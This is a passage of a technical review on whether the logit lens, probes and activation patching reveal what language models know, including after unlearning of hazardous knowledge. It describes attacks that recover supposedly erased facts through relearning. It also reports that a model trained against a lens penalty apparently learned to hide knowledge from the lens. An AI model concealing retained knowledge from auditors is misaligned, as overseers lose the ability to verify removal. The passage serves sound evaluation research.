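They located the suppression by using the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the next-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the final layer's attention heads by 9 and its MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect came from the final MLP, which widened the gap by about 7.5 points.

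These curves cover about 100 questions per model, all of which the model got wrong. The gap must therefore end above zero, because the model's answer is by definition the most probable token. If early layers give both numbers almost no probability, the gap also starts near zero. Suppose the right count's probability rises from 1% to 20% while the wrong count's rises from 1% to 60%. The gap grows from 0 to 40 points, even though the right count was never ahead of the wrong one and its probability rose twentyfold. The researchers acknowledge that their measure combines a rise in the wrong answer's probability with a fall in the right one's.

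Qwen's tendency to answer 1 suggests another explanation. A late layer might raise the score of "1" on every prompt, so that it would appear to suppress the right count when that count was 2 or 3 and to help when it was 1. We could test this by plotting the layer's effect separately for each correct count, including questions the model got right.

To check for causal effects, the researchers patched activations between prompts with different counts. They found one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B's final layer that worked against the right answer, with a restoration score of around −10% to −15%, and no head that specialised in carrying the count. However, they used only pairs in which the model already scored the right count above the average of its two main rivals on the first prompt, so we can learn little from the patching about the cases in which the model was most clearly wrong. They left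 attempts to reduce the errors to future work, so we don't know whether blocking the suspected components would make these models count correctly.

The probes show that the hidden states contain information about spelling. But the researchers trained a separate probe for each letter, so each probe had learned which letter to count, whereas the model has to work that out from the prompt. A successful probe at the word's last token is therefore weak evidence that the model had the count ready as an answer.

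### DoLa and the opposite assumption

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) assumed in *DoLa* that facts grow stronger in later layers, so their method favours words whose probability rises late in the network. In their example, about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is a plausible continuation at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more likely only in the higher layers. If late layers usually suppressed facts, the opposite method, giving middle layers more weight, might make a model more accurate.

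For each new token, DoLa works as follows:

1. Apply the output step to a chosen range of earlier layers, as in the logit lens.
2. Select the layer whose readout differs most from the final output.
3. Discard every token with less than a tenth of the top token's output probability.
4. Score each remaining token by the logarithm of its output probability divided by its probability at the selected layer.

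If Seattle has 40% at both layers while Olympia rises from 5% to 30%, the ratio of later to earlier probability is 1 for Seattle and 6 for Olympia, so DoLa gives Olympia 86% of the probability shared between them. But if a model really did suppress the right answer, DoLa would make that answer even less likely. If Canberra fell from 30% to 20% while Sydney rose from 20% to 50%, DoLa would reduce Canberra's share of the two from 29% to 21%.

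TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 25.6% to 32.2% on a version with exactly one correct option per question. Chuang and colleagues reported improvements on most tests for four sizes of LLaMA model, all from the same family.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. They first corrected the scoring, because the original paper had treated DoLa's raw scores as log-probabilities without applying a softmax, which can unfairly reward or penalise longer answers. On a second TruthfulQA measure, which allows several correct answers, the correction reduced LLaMA-7B's reported score from 0.64 to 0.52, still clearly better than the 0.41 it scored without DoLa.

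The improvement mostly did not carry over to other models. Accuracy on the single-answer version rose in two of the ten models (LLaMA-7B and Pythia-6.9B), stayed the same in five and fell in three. The largest fall was from 44% to 39%, in Qwen 2 72B. On FACTOR, a test of factual text completion, LLaMA-7B gained five points, Pythia-6.9B lost three and no other model changed by more than one. Da Silva and colleagues reported the best settings they found for each model, which should have favoured DoLa.

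They also looked for the pattern that DoLa relies on. On TruthfulQA, the probabilities of right and wrong answers stayed low through the early layers and then began rising at the same layer, so comparing with an early layer does little to separate them. This is also evidence against a general pattern in which right answers are more probable than wrong ones in earlier layers and less probable later, although a plot of average probabilities could hide small differences in rank.

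*Steering off Course* reports that Gemma 2 9B, unlike the other models, had a top-token probability of nearly 1.0 even in early layers. A high probability in an early readout is therefore not enough to show that a model has found an answer. An analyst would have to establish whether a particular model's late layers tend to add or remove facts before assuming either.

### Definitions of knowing

So far, "the model knew" has meant that a readout favoured the right answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact definition. For a given question and method of scoring answers, it takes every pair of one correct and one plausible incorrect answer. The model's knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, and knowledge is perfect when this is true of every pair. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question,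 but the paper tests only one wording per question to save computation.

External scoring methods may use only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely the model is to write an answer, or to say "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal methods may also use hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal method ranks answers better than *any* external one.

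The internal method used a linear probe, trained on hidden states from questions paired with proposed answers, to tell right answers from wrong ones. Most of the training questions were ones the model could already answer. The test used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. If none of the samples matched the reference answer, the reference answer was added by hand.

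The internal method did better than the three external ones for every model and type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. A 40% gap could mean ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

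One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The correct answer had the higher probability of being written in three pairs, the higher probability of "True" in five, and the higher probe score in all eight. But a rule that preferred answers repeating a word from the question would also have scored eight out of eight. That doesn't explain the overall results, but it illustrates why a trained probe's success on one question is hard to interpret.

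The probe and the lens support different claims. The probe's input is a hidden state computed after the model has read "Volvo Buses" as a proposed reply, so it tests whether the model's states help to *recognise* a correct answer. The lens is applied to a state computed from the question alone, so it tests whether the answer can be found there without being supplied. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, just as a person may recognise a name without being able to recall it.

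Like any trained probe, it can also rely on directions that the model doesn't use to produce output. Halawi and colleagues argue that success with the logit lens is more meaningful in this respect, because the correct answer then lies along directions that the model's output step uses. Good results with a trained probe therefore don't confirm a weak logit lens result. If the lens finds nothing, that doesn't refute the probe's results either, because the probe can detect information in formats that the lens misses.

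Predicting whether an answer is wrong is easier than knowing the right one. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained classifiers on logit-lens measurements, such as the rank of the model's chosen token at each layer. For Llama-3-8B, the classifier judged whether answers to trivia questions were correct with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) found that right and wrong predictions differ in confidence several layers before the output. Neither measure identifies the correct answer, since a model could be unsure about "Sydney" without having a better candidate.

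*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines knowledge entirely by what a model writes. Under its definitions, a model *encodes* a fact if it usually completes it correctly in at least one of two prompts built around the original Wikipedia passage. It *knows* the fact only if it usually answers each of four questions correctly, including two that reverse the direction of the fact. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of them but couldn't recall 25–33% without writing out their reasoning first.

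Models therefore often give wrong answers about facts they encode, so "it had the fact but didn't produce it" is a reasonable hypothesis before anyone looks inside the model. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out much of the knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. Testing this doesn't require a lens. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but did not directly know.

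### The Canberra case

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". In a middle layer, the logit lens ranks Sydney first, Melbourne second and Canberra third. An analyst might say the model knew the answer was Canberra.

The readout gives little support for this, because the middle layer also favours Sydney. If we apply Gekhman and colleagues' definition to its scores, with the other three cities as the incorrect answers, Canberra scores higher than only one of them, so K is 1/3. If Canberra came second in the final output, the external score would be 2/3, so the middle layer would show less knowledge than the output. We would expect to see a list of Australian cities if the model had computed only that the answer is a city in Australia.

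The cheapest way to learn more is to change what the question asks. The analyst can run "The largest city in Australia is" and read the same layer at the same position. Here are two possible results, with the cities' logits:

| Prompt | Sydney | Melbourne | Canberra | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 9.0 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| Largest city, first possible result | 9.2 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Largest city, second possible result | 9.6 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 7.6 |

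In the first result, Canberra's lead over Perth falls only from 0.9 to 0.7, so its rank on the original question probably reflects a link with Australia that has little to do with being the capital. In the second, Canberra goes from 0.9 ahead of Perth to 1.2 behind. The layer evidently connects Canberra with the word "capital", even though Sydney still ranks first on both prompts.

A result for one country could be a coincidence, so the analyst should repeat the comparison for others whose capital is not their largest city, such as Turkey, Canada and Brazil. If the capital gained on a comparable city in 30 of 40 countries, luck would be unlikely to explain it, since a fair coin gives 30 or more heads in 40 tosses about once in 900 attempts. The analyst should choose the layer and the comparison cities beforehand. It would also help to check whether wrong cities lead in the middle layers for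 countries where the model outputs the right capital.

Rewording the question tests the model's knowledge more directly than reading a middle layer does. If the model answers "Canberra" when asked where Australia's parliament meets, or completes "Canberra is the capital of" with "Australia", it has at least related information. If it also answers "Canberra" to most rewordings of the original question, it is reasonable to say that it had the fact and failed to recall it in one context. That conclusion doesn't depend on where Canberra ranked in the middle layer.

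To show that the model *suppressed* the answer, the analyst would also need to find that Canberra's score falls in the later layers relative to other cities, and that blocking the component responsible for the fall makes the model say "Canberra". With that component blocked, the model should still answer "Sydney" when asked for the largest city. If it answers "Canberra" to that question too, the component was lowering the word's score on any question about Australia, whether or not it was the right answer.

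## Can the lens show whether unlearned knowledge is still there?

Unlearning means editing or fine-tuning a trained model so that it no longer has specific knowledge, such as private data or facts about dangerous pathogens. Developers usually check the result by asking the model questions. But a model can stop giving an answer without losing the underlying information, so researchers also examine the hidden states, often with a lens. They may infer that the knowledge remains if the removed answer appears in a middle layer, and that it is gone if the answer doesn't appear.

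Unlearning should ideally produce a model that nobody could tell apart from one trained without the data. In experiments, researchers can often train such a model for comparison, which they call the retain-only model because it learns only from the data they want to keep. The retain-only model can infer some answers from the question alone, so a trace of an answer in the unlearned model is evidence of remaining knowledge only if it is stronger than the trace in the retain-only model.

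A lens can also miss knowledge that the model still has, because it reads the hidden states of a single run, while the knowledge is stored in the weights. If the model doesn't retrieve a fact during that run, the lens won't find it. This often happened when the Taboo models refused a direct question.

### Early attempts to recover deleted facts

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, deleted facts with model-editing methods such as ROME, which changes a model's weights to alter a single fact. They then tried to extract the deleted answers. Each attack could produce 20 candidates and succeeded if the deleted answer was among them. Attacks that used the model's internals succeeded 38% of the time, and attacks that used only its outputs succeeded 29%. According to Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*,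 this work applied the logit lens to intermediate layers to show that the supposedly erased facts could still be decoded from them.

Allowing 20 candidates makes sense for privacy, since an attacker with a short list of possible passwords can try them all. But it is a lenient test of whether knowledge remains in a model. For a question about which language a person speaks, a list of the 20 most common languages would often include the answer without using the model at all.

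Patil and colleagues also changed the editing method to resist the internal attacks, which cut the attacks' success rate from 38% to 2.4%. The change gave some protection against attacks it was not designed for, but the researchers warn that defences may always lag behind new attacks. The facts could still be in the model even though this kind of attack mostly stopped working.

### Lens accuracy after unlearning

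Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used the logit lens on models that were supposed to have lost hazardous knowledge. They tested Zephyr-7B on 1,273 four-option questions about dangerous biology, along with three altered versions:

- RMU, an unlearning method, pushes the model's hidden states towards a random vector when the text concerns the removed topic.
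- NPO, another unlearning method, trains the model away from the correct answers.
- DPO is a safety-training method, which here taught the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer.

The researchers counted the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer, so they got an answer even when the model would have refused to give one. They did the same with the lens's output after every layer and reported the result from the best layer.

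| Model | Output accuracy | Best lens layer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 64.4% | 66.2% | 1.8 |
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% | 1.9 |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% | 9.1 |
| DPO | 27.9% | 48.2% | 20.3 |

RMU's gain doesn't support a claim of recovered knowledge. The unprotected model gained almost as much, though no knowledge had been removed from it. With a standard error of about 1.3 points, choosing the best layer could easily produce a difference of this size.

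The gains for NPO and DPO are far larger. DPO's gain persists when the prompts use the model's chat format, with accuracy rising from 30.0% to 50.7%. NPO's gain is less robust, shrinking to 2.2 points in that format. (The paper's text gives DPO's lens accuracy as 56%, which matches neither of its tables.)

The prompts may also have contributed to these gains. On a second set of questions, about cybersecurity, NPO scored 29.6% at its best lens layer but 32.7% in its output. If both tests used the same prompts, the best layer shouldn't score lower than the output, because the readout at the last layer is the output. In the lens test, the researchers preceded the questions with an extra instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, which may explain the discrepancy.

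The lens recovered the least knowledge from the RMU model, but other tests in the same paper restored that model to about its original accuracy. Failing to find the answers with the lens was therefore not evidence that the model had lost them. The lens results also put the two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, in the wrong order, since the other tests recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the NPO model.

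This may be partly because the lens was used to look for the letter of the correct answer. To favour the letter C, a model has to process the question, retrieve the relevant fact and match it to the third option. In the unprotected model, the correct letter became readable at layer 19 of 32. RMU disrupts the hidden states much earlier, which may prevent the model from selecting a letter at all. The later layers would then contain no answer for the lens to read, even if the weights that store the facts have hardly changed.

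### A fact that the lens missed

A lens can also miss knowledge that is present in the hidden states. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from its training on TOFU, and a retain-only model is easy to make. The researchers used a small Llama model with one billion parameters and measured erasure by activation patching:

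1. Give the original model, which knows the authors, a question with its correct answer, and record the log-probability of the answer.
2. At one layer, replace the hidden states that predict the answer with those of the retain-only model. The log-probability drops, because these states lack the fact.
3. Repeat this with hidden states from the unlearned model, and divide the second drop by the first.

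A ratio of 0 means the original model can answer just as well from the unlearned model's states as from its own. A ratio of 1 means these states are no more useful than those of a model that never learned the fact. The researchers cap the ratio at 1 and average it over the layers where the first drop is large enough to matter, giving more weight to layers with larger drops. They call the result the Unlearning Depth Score. They also calculated a version that decodes each layer with the logit lens instead of patching.

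One model had been trained to prefer replies like "I don't know". For a question whose answer was "historical fiction", the two versions disagreed about how much of the fact was gone:

| Layer | Erased, according to the logit lens | Erased, according to patching |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.000 | 0.230 |
| 15 (last) | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Overall score | 0.801 | 0.209 |

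At layer 13, patching in the retain-only states lowered the log-probability by 1.299, but patching in the unlearned states lowered it by only 0.299. The ratio of the second drop to the first is 0.230, so most of the fact was still usable. With the lens, the drops were 0.926 for the retain-only states and 2.465 for the unlearned states, a ratio of about 2.66 before the cap.

Another reason to doubt the lens here is that both methods show the fact largely intact at the last layer. If layers 7 to 13 had lost it, later layers would have had to retrieve it again from somewhere else. Lee and colleagues' simpler explanation is that unlearning changed the format of the middle layers' representations. The lens fails because it decodes them with a fixed matrix, but the original model's later layers can still process them.

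As with Patchscopes, patching can also overstate how much knowledge remains, because the later layers might supply the answer "historical fiction" from a partial clue, such as which author the question is about. A low erasure score therefore shows that the hidden states contain enough for a knowledgeable model to answer, but not that the unlearned model could answer by itself.

Lee and colleagues also tested how well 20 measures could distinguish 30 models trained on the authors from 30 that were not. The logit-lens measure did well, with an AUC of 0.927 compared with 0.971 for patching, and it ranked second overall when the researchers included stability under compression and further training. But none of those 60 models had gone through unlearning, so the AUC doesn't show how well the lens works after the changes in format that unlearning can cause.

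### The multilingual erasure study

In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) treat a very low lens reading as confirmation that knowledge is gone. Their main aim was to erase knowledge in many languages by training on only a few. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school chemistry, history and law questions in seven languages. Then they used a version of RMU to erase the chemistry knowledge, changing the weights of one layer and training only on English, Spanish and Portuguese.

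Changing layer 9 worked well by the usual measures. Chemistry accuracy fell from between 64% and 86% to at most 2% in all seven languages, while average accuracy on history and law fell only from 59% to about 55%. To find out whether the edit had removed the knowledge or merely suppressed the answers, the researchers used the logit lens to measure the probability of the correct answer in intermediate layers, which they call recall. These are the English results for chemistry:

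| Model | Output accuracy | Lens recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12% | 23.04% |
| After fine-tuning | 86% | 29.39% |
| After erasure at layer 9 | 2% | 1.50% |
| After erasure at layer 16 | 0% | 2.41% |
| After attempted erasure at layer 30 | 86% | 29.42% |

The researchers conclude from the near-zero recall at layers 9 and 16 that the knowledge is gone from the model's internal representations. However, recall fell far below its level of about 23% before fine-tuning taught the model the answers. Fine-tuning had raised recall by only 6.4 percentage points, and erasure lowered it by 27.9, so most of the fall can't be a loss of what fine-tuning had taught.

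A starting value near 25% suggests that recall is the probability of the correct option's letter. Suppose a model with no chemistry knowledge splits 92% of the probability equally among the four letters, giving each 23%. An edit might lower their total to 6% on chemistry questions, or 1.5% each. Recall would then fall from 23% to 1.5%, even though the model had no chemistry knowledge to remove. Recall could also be close to zero in a model that still gave the correct letter a higher probability than any of the other three.

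The erasure method, RMU, is another reason for caution. Fine-tuning had adjusted weights throughout the model, but the erasure changed only one layer, so whatever the other 31 layers had learned about chemistry was still in their weights. RMU was also the method that left almost no signal for the lens in the experiments by Łucki and colleagues, yet the knowledge was still recoverable.

The study shows that the edit affects the model before its final layers and extends to languages left out of the erasure. The effect also seems specific to the topic, because English recall for history and law hardly changed (32.30% before erasure at layer 9, 32.16% after). These results rule out a simple filter on the output, but not a block on retrieval in the middle of the network.

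The researchers could strengthen their case by reporting the correct letter's share of the total for all four letters. A comparison model fine-tuned on history and law but not chemistry would show what recall to expect from a model never trained on these questions. They could also run two tests that the paper does not report. One is to patch the erased model's hidden states into the fine-tuned one, as Lee and colleagues did. The other is to retrain the erased model on some of the chemistry questions and check whether it also recovers the others.

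### What other tests can establish

| Test | What a positive result supports | Why a negative result doesn't prove removal |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | The hidden states favour the removed answer | The model may not have retrieved the fact, or the lens may not fit the layer's format |
| Trained probe | The hidden states contain information that predicts the answer | The model may not have retrieved the fact in that run |
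| Patching into the original model | The hidden states contain enough for the original model to answer | The model may not have retrieved the fact in that run |
| Retraining on the removed facts | The model relearns them faster than one that never had them | More training, or a different kind, might succeed |
| Retraining on other data | The weights still contained the facts | More training, or a different kind, might succeed |

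Every positive result in this table needs a comparison with a retain-only model.

Łucki and colleagues cite Lynch and colleagues (2024), whose trained probes extracted knowledge from unlearned models about as successfully as from the originals. But a probe, like the lens, reads hidden states from particular runs, so it can miss knowledge the model still has. Models unlearned with RMU had resisted probing in earlier tests, just as they resisted the lens, and their knowledge was still recoverable.

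### Relearning as evidence

If a model answers correctly after retraining on the removed facts, it may have learned them again. Suppose an unlearned model and a retain-only model can each answer 2 of 100 questions about invented authors. After enough training on all 100 answers, both might get 95 right. We couldn't tell from those final scores what the unlearned model had kept.

The speed of relearning is more informative. When Lee and colleagues trained unlearned models for one pass through the removed data, the models regained the ability to write the answers far faster than the retain-only model acquired it. This suggests that the unlearned models had kept something useful, though perhaps not the facts themselves, since familiarity with the authors' names or the style of the answers could also speed up learning.

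A better test uses different facts for retraining and testing. Suppose we retrain both models on 50 of the questions and test them on the other 50. If the retain-only model gets 3 right and the unlearned model gets 30, the retraining data can't explain the difference, because it didn't contain the answers to the test questions. The unlearned model must already have had information about those answers in its weights.

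This works only if the first 50 answers don't help the model guess the others. An author's birthplace, for instance, is a clue to the language they write in. Łucki and colleagues argue for retraining data that has little or no mutual information with the removed knowledge, so that you can infer almost nothing about one from the other. Data on an unrelated subject meets this condition best. If a model recovers specific facts about invented authors after training on unrelated text, it can't have learned them from that text. Łucki and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which RMU and two other methods failed a similar test, because retraining on some of the removed facts brought back others that were not directly related to them.

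Even unrelated training can raise a score without recovering facts. For example, a model might stop refusing or writing nonsense and start guessing. Guessing would raise accuracy on four-option questions to about 25%, but would not explain a rise to 60%. Giving a retain-only model the same training shows how large such effects are.

### Do visible traces predict recovery?

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trace found with a lens predicts what a model will relearn. They examined 398 public models that had unlearned TOFU authors by eight methods. They chose the Jacobian lens because unlearning might have changed the format of the middle layers.

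Each test question pointed to an author without naming them. The researchers counted a trace if any part of the author's name appeared among the top ten tokens at any of the layers and positions they searched. They left out questions where the model's output included the name. They then scored each model's trace rate on a scale from 0, the rate for the retain-only model, to 1, the rate for the original model before unlearning. For example, if the trace rates were 30% for the retain-only model, 60% for the unlearned model and 80% for the original, the unlearned model would score (60 − 30)/(80 − 30) = 0.6.

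The median score was 0.69. In 85% of the unlearned models, traces were more common than in the retain-only model, and in 73% the difference was significant. Methods differed greatly, with a median of 0.00 for NPO and 1.00 for a method that trains models to say "I don't know". The traces didn't appear for similar authors that the models had never learned about, and they remained when the researchers refitted the lens after unlearning. These controls make it reasonable to infer from the traces that most of the models still had information about the authors they were meant to forget.

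The researchers then retrained a selection of the models on some of the removed authors and tested them on others, with the retain-only model as a control. Models with higher lens scores needed fewer training steps to recover (a rank correlation of −0.70) and recovered more answers (+0.35, or +0.45 when compared only with models unlearned by the same method). But the correlation with recovered answers was only +0.18 among models that had passed the standard test of forgetting. An internal check would be most useful for these models, since the others have already visibly failed.

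The lens could not predict *which* facts would return. For individual answers, the version of the score the researchers had specified in advance had an AUC of 0.504, almost exactly chance. The logit lens reached 0.548. The probability the model's output gave to the answer before retraining, which requires no lens, did slightly better at 0.582.

Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning often blocks a retrieval route that many facts share. Retraining on a few authors reopens the route, and what comes back then depends more on the retraining than on each fact's earlier trace. This explanation fits work by Hong and colleagues (2024), which, as Lee and colleagues describe it, found that fine-tuning-based unlearning changed how strongly the MLPs in the final layers activated stored information but left the stored vectors as they were. An auditor could therefore treat a high lens score as a warning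 about the whole model, but not as proof that a particular fact remains.

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) similarly found that, in models with up to 7 billion parameters, a measure of the information left in hidden states correlated strongly with the success of attacks on the unlearned models. This is further evidence that internal traces indicate a model's general vulnerability.

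If lens scores predict recovery, developers might try to improve unlearning by training models to lower those scores. Song and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for traces visible through the lens to the training objective. They compared the resulting models with ones unlearned by GradDiff, which makes the removed data less likely while preserving performance on other data. The patching scores use Lee and colleagues' method, in which higher values mean more complete erasure.

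| Model | Lens score | Patching score | Answers recovered after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| GradDiff, shallow erasure | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| GradDiff, deep erasure | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |

The penalty lowered the lens score, but retraining then recovered more answers, so the penalty didn't make the knowledge harder to recover. Song and colleagues conclude that the model learned to hide the knowledge from the lens. The evidence for hiding is limited because the lens score fell only modestly, the model's general abilities also declined, and each setting had only three training runs.

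The table also shows that models with similar, middling lens scores can differ widely in how many answers retraining recovers. The model without a penalty and the shallow GradDiff model had similar lens scores, but retraining recovered 28.3% of the answers in one and 80.0% in the other. The patching scores distinguished the two models.

Very low lens scores were more informative when nobody had trained the model to achieve them. When retrained, the deep GradDiff model recovered almost nothing, and an RMU model with a lens score of 0.05 recovered nothing, while another RMU model with a score of 0.59 recovered 69.5%. RMU can therefore produce models that resist this kind of retraining. The chemistry erasure by Li and colleagues may have produced one, but they would have to retrain it to find out.
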